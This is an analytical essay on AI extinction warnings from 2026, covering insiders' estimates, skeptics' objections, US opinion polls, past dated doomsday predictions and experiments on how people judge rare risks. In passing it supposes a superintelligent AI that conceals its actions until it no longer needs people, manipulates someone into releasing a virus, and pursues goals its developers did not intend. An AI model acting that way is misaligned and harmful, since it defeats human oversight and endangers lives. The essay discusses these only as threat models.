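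Public warnings could also understate employees' concern if some stay silent because they fear for their jobs. Coxon says that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express more fear in private. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior an Anthropic employee is, the more concerned they are. If so, the worry extends well beyond the few who post about it. But this is one employee's impression, and senior staff may be more concerned partly because they have spent longer among people who take the danger seriously, not only because they have better information.

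Coxon describes disagreement among people with similar access. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well, while many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" them. Since both companies build some of the most capable models in the world, the difference he describes suggests that employees' views depend on whom a company hires and what its staff talk about, as well as on working with such models.

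An anonymous survey of everyone who works with unreleased models, with one question and a fixed date, would show how typical the public warnings are. AI Impacts' surveys cannot show this because they probably include too few researchers from the leading companies. For now, insiders' statements are a better reason to expect AI to advance quickly than to accept any particular probability of extinction.

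### What the skeptics say

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. She told CNN that unfalsifiable claims become like religious arguments.

Her objection affects some of the warnings more than others. Three years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against Williams's 70%, if everyone agreed that his condition had held, but even a decade without one would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's 10%. Soares's claim would be wrong if someone built superhuman AI and people survived, but he wants to prevent anyone from building it.

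Governments sometimes have to act on dangers that nobody can safely test, so the lack of a decisive test is not enough reason to ignore these warnings. It is still fair to ask anyone who gives a probability which events before the predicted disaster would change it. For example, Hubinger's concern depends on AI systems improving themselves, so his estimate should fall if they contribute little to AI research for several years.

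Other skeptics ask how software would kill eight billion people. Larsen suggests that a superintelligent AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus, and Soares suggests that it could create organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that the process fails unless every step happens in the right order and under the right conditions. He adds that instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, yet such weapons are rare because laws and controls on supplies work. Khlaaf also points out that the control systems for nuclear weapons have no connection to the public internet.

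A long chain of steps makes any single plan unlikely to work. A plan with five steps, each with an even chance of success, would succeed about 3% of the time. But twenty independent attempts at those odds would have a 47% chance of at least one success. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether people would notice the first failures and prevent further attempts. They would probably notice a careless AI, but Soares is imagining one that can hide what it is doing until it no longer needs human help.

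Soares thinks the exact method doesn't matter, because a superintelligence would find strategies that people cannot imagine. This argument has some merit, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. But that confidence comes from thousands of games that grandmasters have won against weaker players, and no comparable record exists for superintelligence. Xing calls this kind of appeal "handwaving" and wants laws to rest on physical evidence and measurable consequences.

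Klainerman doubts that a superintelligence of this kind is close. He accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of the machinery they learn with, but argues that this is very different from a process that keeps improving itself without people. He compares the effort to build such a process to the attempt to create life from simple chemicals. Over seventy years, researchers have made many of the components of life but have never got them to sustain one another. He calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible.

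The comparison shows that progress on components does not guarantee that the whole system will work. But the warnings do not depend on AI research becoming fully independent of people soon, since AI that makes human researchers much faster would also bring dangerous systems closer. METR's estimate suggests that some such speed-up has begun. Klainerman's field also moved faster than most mathematicians expected, and he concedes that many of the recent AI-generated proofs are correct.

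Herbert Lin of Stanford University says that programmers have the profound experience of making a lifeless machine do what they want, which makes it easy for them to believe that the machine's powers have no limit. This may explain why some people find the prediction attractive, but it does not show that the prediction is false.

Many of these skeptics do not give a probability either. Someone who calls the warnings handwaving might put the risk at 2% or at one in a billion, and those views would justify very different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody should give a number without a method for estimating it. Hinton seems to agree that no such method exists, though he thinks 10% is not unreasonable.

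### What the public believes

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 American adults in late October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned. According to SmarterArticles, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control.

After the September warnings, POLITICO and the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults about the risk that advanced AI will "someday" destroy humanity. Of these, 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Landymore (2026) covers the poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but that headline goes well beyond the answers, which add up to a majority only if "moderate" is counted.

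Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | Subject | Result |
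|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| POLITICO/Public First, September 2026 | AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| ABC/*Post*/Ipsos, October 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

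The last two polls came out within weeks of each other. A reader could cite one as evidence that nearly three-quarters of Americans fear for humanity's survival, or the other as evidence that only a third see a high risk of extinction. The results are compatible because a person can be concerned about something they think has a 2% chance of happening.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, a week after Hubinger's post. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though "harm" could mean anything from a drained bank account to mass death. Most also wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People who thought AI would probably kill them within a few years would presumably want to stop its development.

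People also worry less about extinction than about more ordinary harms from AI. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI threatening humanity. Democrats were more likely to see a high risk of extinction (40%) than Republicans (24%), whose president had called the warnings a hoax.

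SmarterArticles argues that the September warnings raised public fear, but the increase from 53% to 63% does not show this because the two polls asked different questions. Reuters and Ipsos provide a better comparison because they have asked the same question about AI's impact on society since March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share who thought the impact was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September sample had 1,277 people, and if the August sample was similar in size, a three-point change could easily be chance.

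The same essay treats inaction as a sign that people do not deeply believe in the danger. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that its organizers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The essay also notes that AI was absent from a Gallup survey of Americans' worries, but Gallup did not include AI among the sixteen problems it asked about. The small march is better evidence of weak belief, although people may also stay at home because they think protest is useless.

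### Why "somewhat likely" is not a forecast of imminent disaster

None of the four questions in the table gives a date. Someone who thinks AI has a constant 0.2% chance of destroying humanity each year would put the risk over 500 years at 63%, so she could honestly call the event "somewhat likely". Her estimate for the next ten years would be only 2%, a fifth of Hubinger's.

Phrases like "somewhat likely" are also vague. One person may use it for anything above 50%, and another for any danger worth taking seriously. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of respondents in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Since 63% also thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control, at least 24% must have given both answers. Many of them probably found each statement plausible without comparing the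 two, although a person can hold both views, because a machine does not have to be smarter than people to escape their control.

Answers about concern are even less like forecasts. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 53% in the other survey said AI was likely to do so. Because AI is only one technology, the first figure should have been at least as high as the second if people had been reporting probabilities in both surveys, unless opinion changed between them or some people were unconcerned about an end they thought likely.

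The public seems much less pessimistic about AI when a survey asks for the probability of a specific event by a specific date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If most Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity by 2050, the median would be above 50%, because that would easily meet the threshold. The samples were different, but the gap suggests that most people who call AI likely to destroy humanity either have a later date in mind or do not mean that the chance is above 50%.

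## Earlier predictions of imminent catastrophe and what happened

Scientists and security experts have predicted other catastrophes within about ten years, and several of those deadlines have passed. It is too early to check the warnings about AI from 2026.

### Nuclear explosions by 1970

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, an address to a meeting of American scientists in December 1960, the British novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow said the world had to choose between a risk and a certainty. An agreement to stop nuclear tests might leave the US less secure. Without one, he considered it certain that the arms race would speed up, that China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years, and that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

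He reasoned that plutonium is fairly easy to make, so a dozen or more countries could soon build bombs. He called it a statistical truth that if enough countries had enough bombs, some were bound to explode through accident, folly or madness.

China tested its first bomb in 1964, as Snow expected, but by the end of 1970 only five countries had openly tested one. No nuclear weapon exploded outside a test. In 1966 an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs blew up and scattered plutonium. Those bombs could be said to have gone off only in a loose sense, because there was no nuclear blast.

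A better defense is that his condition did not fully hold. In 1963 the US, the UK and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all tests except those underground. But the American and Soviet stockpiles nearly doubled during the 1960s, so much of the danger he described remained.

Snow's main mistake was to set a date that his argument gave no basis for. If the annual risk of an explosion is 1% and never falls, an explosion is almost certain eventually, but the chance within ten years is only about 10%, and it takes 69 years to reach 50%. To be 95% sure of an explosion within ten years, he would have needed an annual risk of about 26%, and nothing in his address supports a rate that high.

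### Mass starvation in the 1970s

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made an even firmer prediction in *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968), which declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the first edition predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The revised edition of 1971 extended the period through the 1980s. It also predicted at least ten million starvation deaths in each year of the 1970s, and Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

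Ehrlich had real evidence of danger. The world's population was doubling about every 35 years, and in many poor countries every 20 to 30. Food production in those countries had stopped keeping up with population growth around 1958. In 1966, after bad harvests, the world gained 70 million people with no matching increase in food, and the US sent a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich knew about the new wheat and rice varieties behind what was later called the Green Revolution, but thought they could gain "a decade or two" at best.

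Famines did kill large numbers of people in Ethiopia and the Sahel in the early 1970s, in Bangladesh in 1974 and in Cambodia later in the decade. Even high estimates put the combined toll in the millions, not the hundreds of millions, and war or government policy made several of these famines much worse. China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions, ended before Ehrlich wrote.

Ehrlich pointed out that deaths from hunger are hard to count because starving people usually die of a disease. Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb* reports that in 2009 he estimated 200 to 300 million hunger deaths over about forty years. He also cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people a year were already starving when he wrote the book, so ten million a year would not have been an increase.

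The death rate is a clearer test. Ten million extra deaths a year would have raised it by almost three per thousand people. Instead it fell, from 13 per thousand in 1965–74 to 10 per thousand in 1985–90. The population has more than doubled since the book came out, and the average person now eats 24% more calories.

Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing fast, but wrong about food, because the new crops raised harvests far more than he allowed for. He also saw no sign that birth rates in most poor countries would fall as they had in rich ones, but within a few years many were falling.

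### Nuclear terrorism by 2014

In his book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. He reasoned that al-Qaeda wanted a bomb, that Russia and other countries guarded their nuclear material poorly, and that a group with enough highly enriched uranium could build a simple weapon and smuggle it in. He thought governments could prevent such an attack by locking the material up.

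No such attack had happened by 2014, and none has happened since. Governments secured a great deal of nuclear material, and world leaders held four summits on the problem between 2010 and 2016, so Allison can say that the path changed. But the US had been paying to secure Soviet weapons since 1991, so that work was already part of the path in 2004. He probably also underestimated how hard it is to get enough uranium. The largest publicly known seizures were of a few kilograms, and a simple bomb needs tens.

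Scouras's *Framing the Questions* samples analysts' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism and finds that they differ widely. Allison's estimate was high even for his field, as a survey from the following year shows.

### What 85 security experts expected in 2005

Richard Lugar, an American senator who had helped create the program to secure Soviet weapons, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts in late 2004 and early 2005. He received 85 replies from former ministers, generals, diplomats, weapons inspectors and scholars, including Allison. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) lists their names but does not link them to their answers. Lugar had tried to recruit people from both left and right, and sent several dozen of the questionnaires abroad, but he warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

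Lugar's survey is a fairer test than a famous speech or book because he published all the answers before anyone knew the outcome. He asked respondents for the probability of four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Within five years: average (median) | Within ten years: average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| A major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
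| A major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| A "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material, affecting a major part of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

The answers ranged widely. One expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 0%, and four put it at 100%. Many seem to have chosen 50% because they did not know. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a reanalysis of the survey, found that 16% of the answers to that question fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 1% in each of the neighboring ranges.

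None of the four kinds of attack had happened by mid-2023, according to Booker and colleagues. In 2013 sarin gas killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, but Western governments blamed the Syrian army, so it was not the kind of terrorist attack the question described.

The four experts who were certain of a nuclear attack were wrong. The group's ten-year average of 29.2% is much harder to fault, because it implied a 70.8% chance of no attack, which is what happened. In an illustrative calculation, Booker and colleagues combine the spread of the experts' answers with the absence of an attack. This lowers the ten-year average only from 29.2% to 23.2%, and the five-year average from 16.4% to 12.8%.

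People often make the opposite inference. For example, a 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year if the five-year estimates were valid. Yet each of the four averages gave at least a 73% chance of no attack of that kind. Even if the four risks were independent, the chance of five years without any of the attacks would be 39%.

The group's ten-year forecasts did somewhat worse. Assuming independence again, the group's averages imply a 20% chance that none of the four attacks would occur. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent and put the combined ten-year risk at up to 70%, which leaves at least a 30% chance of no attack. Neither figure makes the outcome very surprising, but it suggests that the estimates were too high.

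Booker and colleagues go further and call the experts' predictions poor, partly because so few experts answered 0%. That standard is too harsh. An answer of 0% would have matched the outcome, but nothing known in 2005 ruled out an attack, so 5% or 10% would have been reasonable.

The survey's questions about the spread of nuclear weapons provide a better test. Lugar asked how many more countries would acquire them, and the median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, is known to have done so. Only eight of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question gave a number below two, as did only three of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question. These answers are single numbers, not probabilities, but the errors are large and almost all overestimates.

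The choice of experts may help to explain it. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the danger, and surveyed people whose opinions he valued. When he asked for the world's top priority in this field, 27 of the 85 named his program or one of its aims. Critics quoted by Booker and colleagues add that people who worry about threats are more likely to become security experts, and that a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable. But these are general suspicions, and the survey cannot show how much such biases affected the answers.

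Later writers dropped most of Lugar's cautions. Of 119 documents that cite the survey, Booker and colleagues classed only 14 as critical of its methods or results. A database that accompanies their study, from Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), includes a passage that misstates the 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack "somewhere in the world" as the chance of one on the United States.

### A bet that nobody can settle

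In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that a biological attack or accident ("bioterror or bioerror") would cause a million casualties in one event. The casualties had to occur within six months, and that period had to begin by the end of 2020. The stake was $400, according to UnHerd. Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID* quotes Rees as saying that some better-informed colleagues thought such a catastrophe even more likely than he did.

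COVID-19 officially killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020 alone, so the death toll is not in dispute and the bet depends on where the virus came from. Rees wins if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker wins if it passed to people from a wild animal. Rees returned to the bet in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), six months after the deadline, when the origin was still unknown. US intelligence agencies have since reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, later expected that Rees would have to pay, though he thinks that would be the wrong result. No final settlement appears to have been announced.

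Even proof of the virus's origin might not settle the argument, because people could still disagree about what counts as a bioerror. In *All We Have Is Each Other*, Ostertag quotes Rees's definition of a bioerror as something that has the same effect as a terrorist attack but arises "from inadvertence rather than evil intent". That might include a scientist catching the virus from a bat while collecting samples or, on a loose reading, a trader unknowingly selling an infected animal.

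The terms specified which health agencies' casualty figures would count, and that part turned out to be easy. They should also have specified who would decide the cause, by what date, and what would happen if nobody could.

### Pandemic warnings that proved right

Whatever started COVID-19, specialists had described the danger of such a pandemic for years. In 2007 a team of microbiologists in Hong Kong called the combination of SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats and the custom of eating exotic mammals in southern China a "time bomb". The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025*, published in 2008, considered a pandemic of a new respiratory disease and listed China and Southeast Asia among its possible starting points. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-moving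 respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about three months later.

The pandemic was smaller than the board's scenario. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly a fiftieth of the number that would count as a global catastrophe. The warnings were still essentially right, and governments that had acted on them would have been better prepared.

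None of these warnings specified 2019 or 2020 as the start of a pandemic. This made them easier to get right, but a more precise date would have been hard to justify. At the rate Marani and colleagues estimated from past epidemics, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 had only about an 8% chance of starting in any given five years.

Pandemic specialists had also raised false alarms. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. In 2005 David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' response to bird flu, said that a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. Bird flu did not cause a pandemic in the years that followed. Someone who remembered only these two cases in 2019 would have had good reason to ignore warnings of a pandemic, shortly before COVID-19 spread worldwide.

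### Disasters that warnings may have prevented

A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people act on the warning. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on January 1, 2000, they would treat the year as 1900. Programmers warned that banks, power grids and hospitals could fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day.

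The year 2000 computer bug caused few serious problems partly because programmers found and fixed it in many important systems. Some systems that they missed did fail. In northern England, about 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome because a hospital computer miscalculated their ages. The most alarming predictions probably also exaggerated what would have happened without the repairs. Italy and Russia began their repairs late and spent much less than the US, yet they had few serious problems, though this may be partly because they depended less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed.

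Judging such a warning requires two probabilities, the chance of disaster if nobody acts and the chance if people do. Suppose an engineer puts the first at 50% and the second at 2%. If people make the repairs and nothing happens, the outcome tests only her 2% estimate. Evidence for the 50% estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as systems that nobody repaired.

This defense doesn't work for every forecast. Repairs were already well under way when the economist Ed Yardeni put the chance of a global recession caused by the computer fault at 70%, so he should have allowed for them. The world economy grew strongly in 2000.

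### What a list of failed predictions can show

Lists of failed doomsday predictions are popular, but they can't be used to calculate how often such predictions fail, because they leave out the ones that came true. Suppose experts make 1,000 dated warnings and 300 come true. A writer could list 20 of the failures or 20 of the successes, and readers couldn't work out the 30% success rate from either list. The problem is worse for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

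Snow, Ehrlich and Allison come from this kind of selected sample. People remember Ehrlich partly because his book was confident and sold well. The Conversation reports that it had sold more than 2 million copies by 1971 and that he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. A cautious biologist who expected some serious famines but gave no date would have sold fewer books and would not appear on lists of past predictions.

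To estimate a real failure rate, researchers would have to collect every dated warning from a given year before the outcomes were known, then follow them all. Lugar did something close to this for one group of experts, but his survey covers only a few outcomes, many of them related.

The famous cases are still useful for examining how a prediction went wrong. All three men started from a real danger: thousands of nuclear weapons, millions of hungry people, or poorly guarded stores of uranium. Their evidence of the danger was much better than their evidence that disaster would come within ten years. Snow treated something that would happen eventually as something that would happen soon, Ehrlich assumed that a few bad years would continue, and Allison went from what terrorists could do to what they probably would do.

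Among the AI warnings of 2026, Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% within three years most resembles these predictions, because it is confident and near-term. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is less confident, so the failure of people who were nearly certain provides little evidence about its accuracy.

Some AI forecasters also have a measured trend in what AI can do. This gives them a better basis for predicting when powerful AI will arrive than Snow had for predicting when a nuclear weapon would explode by accident, because he had no such trend. But Ehrlich had a measured trend in population growth, and although the population kept growing much as he expected, the mass starvation he thought must follow did not come.

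## Experiments on how people estimate rare and vivid events

Snow, Ehrlich and Allison each had good evidence of a danger but little evidence that disaster was close. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments that may help explain how people confuse the two. They usually ask about events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from floods, so they can check the answers. Hardly any of the experiments concern global catastrophes, so applying the results to AI forecasts requires extrapolation.

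### Examples that come easily to mind

People who don't know how common something is may judge by how easily they can remember or imagine an example. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this shortcut the "availability heuristic" in 1973. It often works, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones, but heavy news coverage can also make a rare event easy to remember.

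*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's estimates for 41 causes of death in the US with official statistics. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, judged which cause in each pair killed more people. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Participants usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other.

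In another experiment, students learned the true death toll for one cause, then estimated the tolls for other causes. The table shows average answers from 39 students who had been told that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Students' estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
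| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 times too high |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 8 times too high |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1.2 times too high |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 2.5 times too low |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.2 times too low |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 18 times too low |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 28 times too low |

The students overestimated deaths from every cause that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from most of the common ones. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for less dramatic ones of similar frequency. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but the students thought tornadoes killed five times as many. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and one from lightning.

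The newspaper also reported 278 homicides, 29 suicides and no deaths from diabetes, although homicide caused the fewest deaths of the three. The students still underestimated how common homicide was. Publicity seems to raise estimates above those for similar but less publicized events, but the estimates can still be too low.

Warning people about the problem did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed 29 students a list of badly misjudged pairs, explained how publicity and vivid memories might have caused the errors, and asked for better answers. On average, 53.8% of them improved on the earlier answer to a given pair, compared with 52.4% of students who received no explanation. Knowing about availability may therefore not be enough to correct for it.

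People can easily imagine an AI catastrophe after watching a film about rogue machines or reading a dozen posts by frightened researchers. That ease is a poor guide to the probability, unless the posts contained new evidence. Availability can also make people complacent, because nobody can remember a global catastrophe. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite field surveys by geographers in which people judged natural hazards more accurately if the last major one was recent. By that logic, people should be especially poor judges of disasters that have never happened.

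### Does availability explain the errors?

Later researchers have disputed why people misjudge causes of death. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, point out that psychologists had mostly used availability to explain such results afterward, without testing predictions derived from it. They tested four possible explanations on three sets of risks, and two predicted people's choices about equally well. One is that people count the deaths they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. The other is that people have a roughly accurate idea of each frequency, but uncertainty pulls their estimates toward the average.

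The pull toward the average can produce large errors even if drama has no effect. Suppose a person has noisy information about two causes that kill 2 and 200,000 people a year, and knows that a typical cause kills about 1,000. If she takes the geometric mean of her information and the typical figure, she will answer about 45 and 14,000. The first estimate is 22 times too high, and the second is 14 times too low. This explains the general pattern in the table but not the difference between tornadoes and lightning.

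Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann found in *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012) that deaths within a person's social circle best predicted their judgments of risk, and that examples from the media added almost nothing. Their participants were students judging cancers and other ordinary causes of death. Nobody has lost a relative to an AI catastrophe, so people judging that risk may have to rely on media examples.

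Economists have questioned whether the errors show bias. Benjamin and Dougan (1997), in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, reanalyzed the 1978 data and concluded that they are consistent with unbiased estimates by people with little information. For example, students mostly know other young people, who die in car crashes far more often than from strokes. In *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*, Olivier Armantier tested this by asking one group about risks to the whole population and another about risks to people their own age. Both groups still overestimated rare risks and underestimated common ones, though the cause remains unclear.

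The experiments show that people overestimate events already known to be rare. Whether an AI catastrophe is unlikely is disputed, so these results don't establish that people overestimate the risk of extinction from AI. A person who says 10% may be overestimating a true risk of 0.1% or underestimating a true risk of 40%.

### A better story is a less likely one

Adding a detail to a prediction can make it more believable, but can never make it more probable. For any two events A and B,

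P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens)

The last term cannot exceed 1, so A and B together cannot be more likely than A alone. This is the conjunction rule.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that even professional forecasters give estimates that break the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. At a forecasting congress in July 1982, they divided 115 analysts from industry, universities and research institutes into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

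Every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, so the longer prediction cannot be more likely than the shorter one. Mentioning the invasion evidently made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

Catastrophe scenarios contain many such reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each step in the following story has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened.

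| Step | Chance that the story is right up to this point |
|---|---|
| A company automates AI research | 80% |
| An AI far more capable than people follows within a year | 64% |
| The AI has goals its developers did not intend | 51% |
| Nobody notices before the AI is in wide use | 41% |
| The AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 33% |

The whole story has only a one in three chance of coming true, even with generous odds at each step. But each step makes the story more coherent, and a reader who finds every step plausible may find the ending plausible too. A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* has far more steps, so its exact sequence of events is very unlikely.

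Long before he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his essay *Burdensome Details* that every specific claim in a story about the future needs its own support. If a futurist says that China will start an arms race, a reader should ask why it would be China.

The rule helps skeptics less than it seems to, because it applies to the chance of one story, and other stories may also end in catastrophe. A skeptic can also make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Nine steps at 60% each give a total chance of 1%, while nine at 90% each give 39%. If the early steps would make the later ones much more likely, 90% may be the better figure, and a skeptic who considers each step in isolation will miss this.

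### When a detail is also information

The forecasters' answers have an innocent explanation. Each analyst saw only one of the two predictions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and a Soviet invasion was a real possibility. Analysts who read about an invasion may have thought of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. If so, the 0.14% estimate was too low, and the 0.47% estimate may have been reasonable.

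Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence about which estimate was better. The experiment shows that wording shifted the analysts' judgments, but this doesn't mean the higher judgment was wrong. Likewise, if a person becomes more worried after reading a scenario about AI, that doesn't show that the greater worry is mistaken.

Someone who has read a detailed scenario can check whether they learned anything new from it. They have a good reason to revise their estimate if they had never considered that AI might speed up AI research. But if they had already allowed for this, added details such as a company's name, a month and a conversation between officials are no reason to raise it. In either case, their probability for catastrophe in general must be at least as high as their probability for the scenario.

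Critics also doubt that people in these experiments understand the questions as the researchers intend. Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. One of his reasons is that, on a common interpretation, probability describes how often something happens in a long series, so the conjunction rule would not apply to a single event such as a break in relations in 1983. But forecasters who give probabilities for single events have rejected that interpretation, and bettors who ignored the rule would lose money.

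A betting experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Yudkowsky describes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, avoids most of this dispute because the payout did not depend on the meaning of "probability". Students could win $25 if a sequence they chose appeared when the researchers rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green at the start, so the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does. Students apparently preferred the longer one because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

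The error is real, but how often people make it depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. People make it much less often when asked about numbers of cases, such as how many people out of 100 fit a description. In 2001, Kahneman and his critic Ralph Hertwig ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as referee. Asking for frequencies did not remove the error by itself, but the error disappeared when the questions were worded more clearly and had no distracting extra items. Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted the results differently.

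### Listing the ways it could happen

Describing an event by its parts also tends to raise estimates of its probability, even if the list adds no new possibilities. Tversky and Derek Koehler called this "unpacking" in *Support Theory* (1994). In one of their studies, people estimated on average that 58% of deaths in the US had natural causes. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to more than 70%, although the three categories cover the same deaths.

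The higher figure was closer to the truth. In the statistics that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, disease caused about 92% of deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide combined. People who thought only of "natural causes" had apparently failed to consider some of them. But unpacking also raised estimates for unnatural deaths, which were already several times too high, so the higher estimates it produces aren't necessarily more accurate.

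Tversky and Koehler also found that people judge an event less likely when researchers list the specific things that could happen instead. A report that lists twelve ways AI could destroy civilization but mentions survival only as "no catastrophe" will probably raise its readers' estimates of the risk. A fairer report would also list ways the world could avoid disaster, such as slower progress, better safety methods, regulation after a smaller accident, or machines that are easier to control than people feared.

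Later experiments by Steven Sloman and colleagues, in 2004, found that listing unusual examples can instead lower an estimate. People who read "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" thought death from disease less likely than people who read only "disease". Describing an obscure route to extinction, such as an AI that cools the planet to help its computers, could therefore make extinction seem less likely.

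People can underestimate a danger when some of its possible causes are left out. In another 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people should have assigned much more probability to "all other problems", but they raised it only slightly. Car mechanics made the same mistake. Someone who reads a short list of possible disasters and finds each one unlikely may likewise forget how many are missing.

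When a forecaster's estimates are inconsistent, logic alone doesn't determine which one to change. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050, then gives 4% to an engineered pandemic, 3% to a war, 3% to an AI takeover and 2% to failing infrastructure, all involving AI. The parts add up to 12%. If no catastrophe could belong to two categories, the forecaster must raise the 5% or lower some of the parts.

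### "Fifty-fifty" and one in 15 million

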